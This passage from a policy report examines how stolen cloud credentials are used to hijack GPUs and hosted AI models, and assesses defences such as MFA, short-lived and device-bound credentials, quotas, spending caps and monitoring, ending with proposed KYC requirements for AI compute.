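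| Azure | Users who manage resources through the website (from October 2024) or through command-line and similar tools (from October 2025) | Identities made for programs; requests that only read information |
| Google Cloud | Resellers (from April 2025), personal accounts (from May 2025) and company accounts without single sign-on (from September 2026) | Service accounts, which programs use; company accounts with single sign-on, which had no date as of June 2026 |

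All three providers exempt programs from multi-factor authentication (MFA), because a backup script can't enter a code from a phone. A stolen access key therefore works without a second factor. Truffle Security found 526 working root keys in August 2026, more than a year after AWS finished introducing MFA for root users. A copied session token also bypasses MFA, because the user has already logged in.

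Azure's requirement goes further than AWS's because it covers commands that start machines. But it applies only to requests for managing Azure resources. Prompts to a hosted model go to a different address, so the requirement doesn't cover them, and it would not have disabled the keys that Storm-2139 allegedly stole.

Some Azure customers ran scripts under ordinary user accounts, and those scripts now have to change. One older login method, in which a program submits a stored password, doesn't work with MFA. Microsoft let customers with complex systems postpone the second stage of the MFA requirement until July 2026, and they can still ask for a temporary exemption.

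An AWS customer can go further than AWS does by writing a policy that requires MFA to start a GPU instance. This would block a thief who has only a key, but it would also block any program that starts GPU instances overnight.

The type of second factor also matters. AWS recommends passkeys and security keys, which use cryptography to resist fake login pages. They would probably have helped the students whose Azure logins intruders intercepted. A typed code gives less protection against interception because the intruder can immediately pass it to the real site.

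### Credentials that expire or work on only one device

AWS recommends temporary credentials in place of long-term access keys. One intruder Mandiant investigated in late 2025 used keys that had probably leaked three years earlier. Temporary credentials would have expired before that intrusion. They would probably also have expired before the November 2025 hijacker found them in public storage.

Expiry helps less against malware that steals a credential while it is in use. The November 2025 hijacker needed 11 minutes to create a new administrator. If a credential lasts an hour and is stolen at a random moment, there is an 82% chance that it has at least 11 minutes left. If it lasts 15 minutes, the chance is 27%. Once the hijacker has created a new user with its own long-term key, the first credential's expiry no longer matters, so the firm would also have to block long-term keys throughout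 the account.

Developers often use long-term keys for convenience. AWS now has a command, "aws login", that gives their software short-lived credentials after an ordinary login.

Google has tried to make stolen browser sessions useless. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains the method. When a user logs in, security hardware in the computer creates a pair of cryptographic keys, one of which can't leave the machine. The website then issues short-lived cookies, the small files that contain session tokens. To get a new cookie, the browser has to prove that it still has access to the key in the hardware, so a thief who copies a cookie can't renew it when it expires.

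Chrome for Windows gained Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in April 2026. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that it was on by default for users of Workspace, Google's office software. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" but give no figure. Each website has to add support for it, and Google is still extending it to logins that pass through an employer's identity service. It doesn't protect API keys stored in files, and malware that remains on the computer may still be able to use the victim's browser.

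Device binding could also make accounts harder to sell. Someone who passes a selfie check and sells the login would have to hand over the computer too, or keep it running for the buyer.

### Restricting where a key works and what it can do

Kirk recommends limiting API keys to a known range of network addresses. A stolen key then fails from any other address, without anyone having to read an alert. This would have blocked the first requests in both AWS cases of November 2025, since one hijacker used virtual private networks and the other worked from an outside hosting company. It would also block scanners that find keys on GitHub and try them within minutes. Kirk gives no figures on how many thefts these limits prevent, but they seem best suited to the leaked-key cases.

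Address limits fail when the hijacker's requests come from an approved address. Davis's own program forwarded the stranger's requests, and the React2Shell miners ran on the victims' own machines. Address limits are also awkward for staff who travel and for programs whose addresses change.

A Google Maps key on a public web page has to work from every visitor's IP address, so the firm can't restrict it by address. It can restrict the key to Maps, so that a stranger who copies it can't use it to run Gemini. Davis could have required a login for his program or taken it down when he no longer needed it.

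### GPU limits that need confirmation

AWS's default quota for its most powerful GPU machines is already zero, but a raised quota can stay high after the need has passed. The November 2025 hijacker apparently found a quota like this.

A safer system would reset an unused quota to zero and raise it again only after a named person confirmed the request. That would probably have stopped the hijacker from launching GPU machines, unless the firm was already using them. It would also have limited the mining campaign's use of GPUs, though not its use of ordinary processors. No provider is known to have tested this system on hijacked accounts.

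The confirmation would have to go to someone the hijacker couldn't impersonate. A hijacker with administrator rights might be able to change the account's phone number, so the provider should keep using the old number for, say, a week after any change.

Firms with several accounts can already get similar protection. Brucato and Clark recommend that the parent organisation block machine types it hasn't approved. This policy overrides user permissions in the accounts below it, so it would have stopped even "backdoor-admin" from starting the machine. The hijacker tried to enter the parent account, where someone could have removed the policy, but apparently failed. The parent organisation can also restrict which hosted models its accounts may use.

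Google's AI service has done nearly the opposite by automatically raising some customers' spending limits. Davis's account had a limit of $2,000. When the stranger's spending pushed its charges past $1,000, Google moved it to a tier with a limit of $20,000 to $100,000. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* (2026) describes the same thing happening to other customers.

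### Alerts and spending caps

An alert helps only if it arrives early enough to limit the losses. A relative of the owners of a Brazilian tyre shop wrote on Google's developer forum that a warning of suspicious activity came two hours after an attack, and that billing data took ten hours to appear. The post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, reports a bill of about $14,000.

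The Mexican developers' charges averaged about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, a two-hour delay costs $3,400 and a ten-hour delay costs $17,000. Charges can accumulate much faster. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* quotes Danan, a developer who lost another $5,000 in the five minutes he spent looking for the source of the charges. Two hours at that rate would cost $120,000. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that, according to Google, LLMjacking has generated more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges. That makes Sysdig's similar worst-case estimate from 2024 seem more plausible.

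The provider should send alerts to more than one person, through a channel outside the account where a hijacker can't delete them. Some customers will still miss or ignore them, as happened with the 2019 workshop leak and GitGuardian's email campaign, so alerts can't be the only defence.

A spending cap doesn't need anyone to respond, but if its billing data is several hours old, it will stop an attack several hours late. Danan said he had caps in place, and Google still charged him $10,138. Davis had a budget of $7 and a hard cap of $1,400, and his bill was 13 times the cap.

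### Behavioural monitoring and false alarms

Providers and customers can compare each request with the account's usual activity. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* suggests that firms that don't normally use dry runs should treat one as an early warning. Brucato and Clark say the same about a request to run a hosted model that nobody in the account uses. AWS also advises customers to check for keys used from unfamiliar regions.

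One unusual request is weak evidence of a hijacking, since an employee may be traveling or have started a new project. GuardDuty therefore combines several signals into a single critical alert. AWS calls this "highly effective" in the mining campaign, but it is judging its own product and doesn't say how many hijackings GuardDuty misses or how often it flags innocent customers.

Those error rates matter because hijacked accounts are rare. A hypothetical provider has one million accounts, of which 1,000 are hijacked. Its detector catches 90% of the hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

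| | Hijacked | Not hijacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 alerts, 900, or about 8%, correctly identify hijacked accounts. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would cut off 11 legitimate users for each hijacker. If its staff spent 15 minutes on each alert instead, they would need more than 2,700 hours, and many hijackers would finish before anyone reviewed their case.

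If the provider reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about 47% of alerts would be correct. It could also check only accounts whose GPU use has just jumped. Suppose there are 20,000 of these and 500 are hijacked. With the original error rates, the detector would flag 450 hijacked accounts and 195 innocent ones, so about 70% of its alerts would be correct.

Checking only these accounts would miss the other 500 hijackings, including many that involve only hosted models. The 70% is also probably too high, because an account with a jump in GPU use tends to look unusual even when its real owner is responsible. Still, asking 645 customers a question is much more practical than asking 10,890.

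### Recognising AI jobs from usage data

A provider can try to work out what kind of job a customer is running without reading the customer's code, as Egan and Heim proposed. A large training run keeps many chips busy for days and produces heavy traffic between them, whereas mining produces little of it. Running a finished model for the public usually takes more computing when more people use it.

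Classifying workloads could expose a hijacker who trains a model in an online shop's account, but not in an AI company's account. Small jobs are also harder to classify. Fine-tuning on one machine produces no traffic between machines, and the November 2025 run lasted only five minutes. No victim or provider in the table is known to have discovered a hijacking this way, so these cases provide no evidence that it works.

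Confidential computing uses hardware protections, including encryption, to hide a customer's data from the provider even while a program is using it. The provider can still count the chips and hours and measure network traffic, so it could roughly classify the workload. But it would need the customer's cooperation to run monitoring software inside the machine, and a hijacker who controlled the account could refuse.

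Kelly and Saade describe a tension between monitoring accounts and meeting customers' demand for privacy. Login records can show where employees are and when they work. Providers training a shared detection model could add random noise to protect customers' information, but Kelly and Saade warn that this can make the model less accurate. Even a small loss of accuracy could matter. In the invented example, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would halve the share of alerts that are correct, to about 4%.

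### Who pays for a hijacking

Cloud providers generally hold customers responsible for what happens with their credentials. A Google representative told the Mexican developers that they were responsible under the company's "shared responsibility" model. The developers feared that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt them. One of them wrote on Reddit that Google should be able to freeze a service until someone reviews a spike, according to Tom's Hardware.

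Refunds seem to depend partly on persistence. Google waived Davis's bill after he spent several days getting past automated replies. It told Danan it had found no evidence of fraud, and it had refused him a refund by the time The Register spoke to him.

In *Urgent Request for Remediation and Compensation Plan*, another customer quotes a notice from Google suspending a project for activity "consistent with hijacking". Google suggested in the notice that the customer may have published the credentials by accident. Google can therefore recognise a hijacking and still leave the customer disputing the bill. However, these reports come from the customers themselves, and people who got a quick refund have less reason to post.

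If customers pay for hijacked usage, the provider earns money from it and has less reason to build a cap that works in real time. If the provider always pays, customers have less reason to protect their keys. Customers could instead pay up to the cap they chose, and the provider could cover anything above it. Under that rule, Davis would have owed at most $1,400.

### The comparison with banks

Banks keep monitoring accounts after opening them. US banks must also report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury Department, and the reporting form includes a category for account takeover. Consumers who promptly report an unauthorised electronic transfer have limited liability, which gives banks a financial reason to catch thieves. Business accounts, which are more like most cloud accounts, don't get the same protection.

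Stolen money often goes to another account whose holder a bank has identified, and the bank may be able to freeze the money or reverse the transfer. Nobody can recover GPU time that a hijacker has used, and the provider may have no record of who received it.

A bank also sees the amount and destination of each payment, whereas a cloud provider usually doesn't know what its customers' programs are doing. Delaying a payment for a few hours is often only inconvenient, but delaying a machine that a firm's software has requested automatically could take down the firm's website.

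Bank-style reporting could also overwhelm whoever receives the reports. If the invented provider reported every alert, it would send the government the names of 9,990 customers whose accounts had not been hijacked. It would be better to report only hijackings that the provider or the customer had confirmed.

### What a KYC rule for AI computing would need

To connect AI jobs with people, a KYC rule would have to require each customer to name the people who may approve GPU use. In the hypothetical firm with 40 employees, these could be the six who already have permission. Each would use a credential bound to a device, and the firm would assign responsibility for each program that starts GPU machines to one of the six. The provider could then verify six people instead of 40.

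The rule should also require short-lived credentials for such programs, along with fixed limits on what machines they can start and for how long.

The rule would also have to make providers reconfirm a customer's approval when GPU use jumps. The trigger should depend on the account's history, because the compute thresholds in current laws are far too high to catch a hijacker. The trigger could be as low as one eight-GPU machine in an account that hasn't used one for 90 days. The provider would contact a named user on a registered device and hold the launch until that person answered.

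The same check could apply to hosted models. If Google had paused the Mexican developers' service when their charges reached ten times the normal monthly bill, they would have lost about $1,800. At the attack's average rate, charges reached that level after about an hour. The check would work only if billing data arrived quickly and the provider did not raise the spending limit because of charges that nobody had confirmed.

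Kelly and Saade's list of good practices, which cloud providers helped write, already includes extra checks before a higher-risk account receives resources. The new rule would extend such checks to old accounts in good standing. It would have to make the cloud provider responsible for them even when a reseller handles the customer, since Kelly and Saade note that resellers typically can't see their customers' activity.

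Monitoring for jumps in use wouldn't catch a hijacker who took 1% of an AI company's 10,000 chips. For a customer that size, the rule would have to require the company to link every job to a named employee in its own scheduling software, and to check regularly for jobs that nobody recognises.

Finally, providers would need a duty to report compromises. They would tell the account holder immediately through a separate channel, and tell the government once someone had confirmed the hijacking. The report should identify the holder as the victim and list the times, network addresses, machine types and chip-hours. The provider should also subtract the hijacker's computing from the victim's total, so that the victim doesn't appear to be nearing a compute threshold. Customers would have a matching duty to tell the provider about leaked keys. They would probably comply more readily if their liability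 for hijacked usage ended when they reported the leak.

None of these requirements would prevent an authorised user from approving a job and then letting a stranger use the machine. The provider would know who approved the job and could hold that person responsible, but would not know who was using the GPUs.
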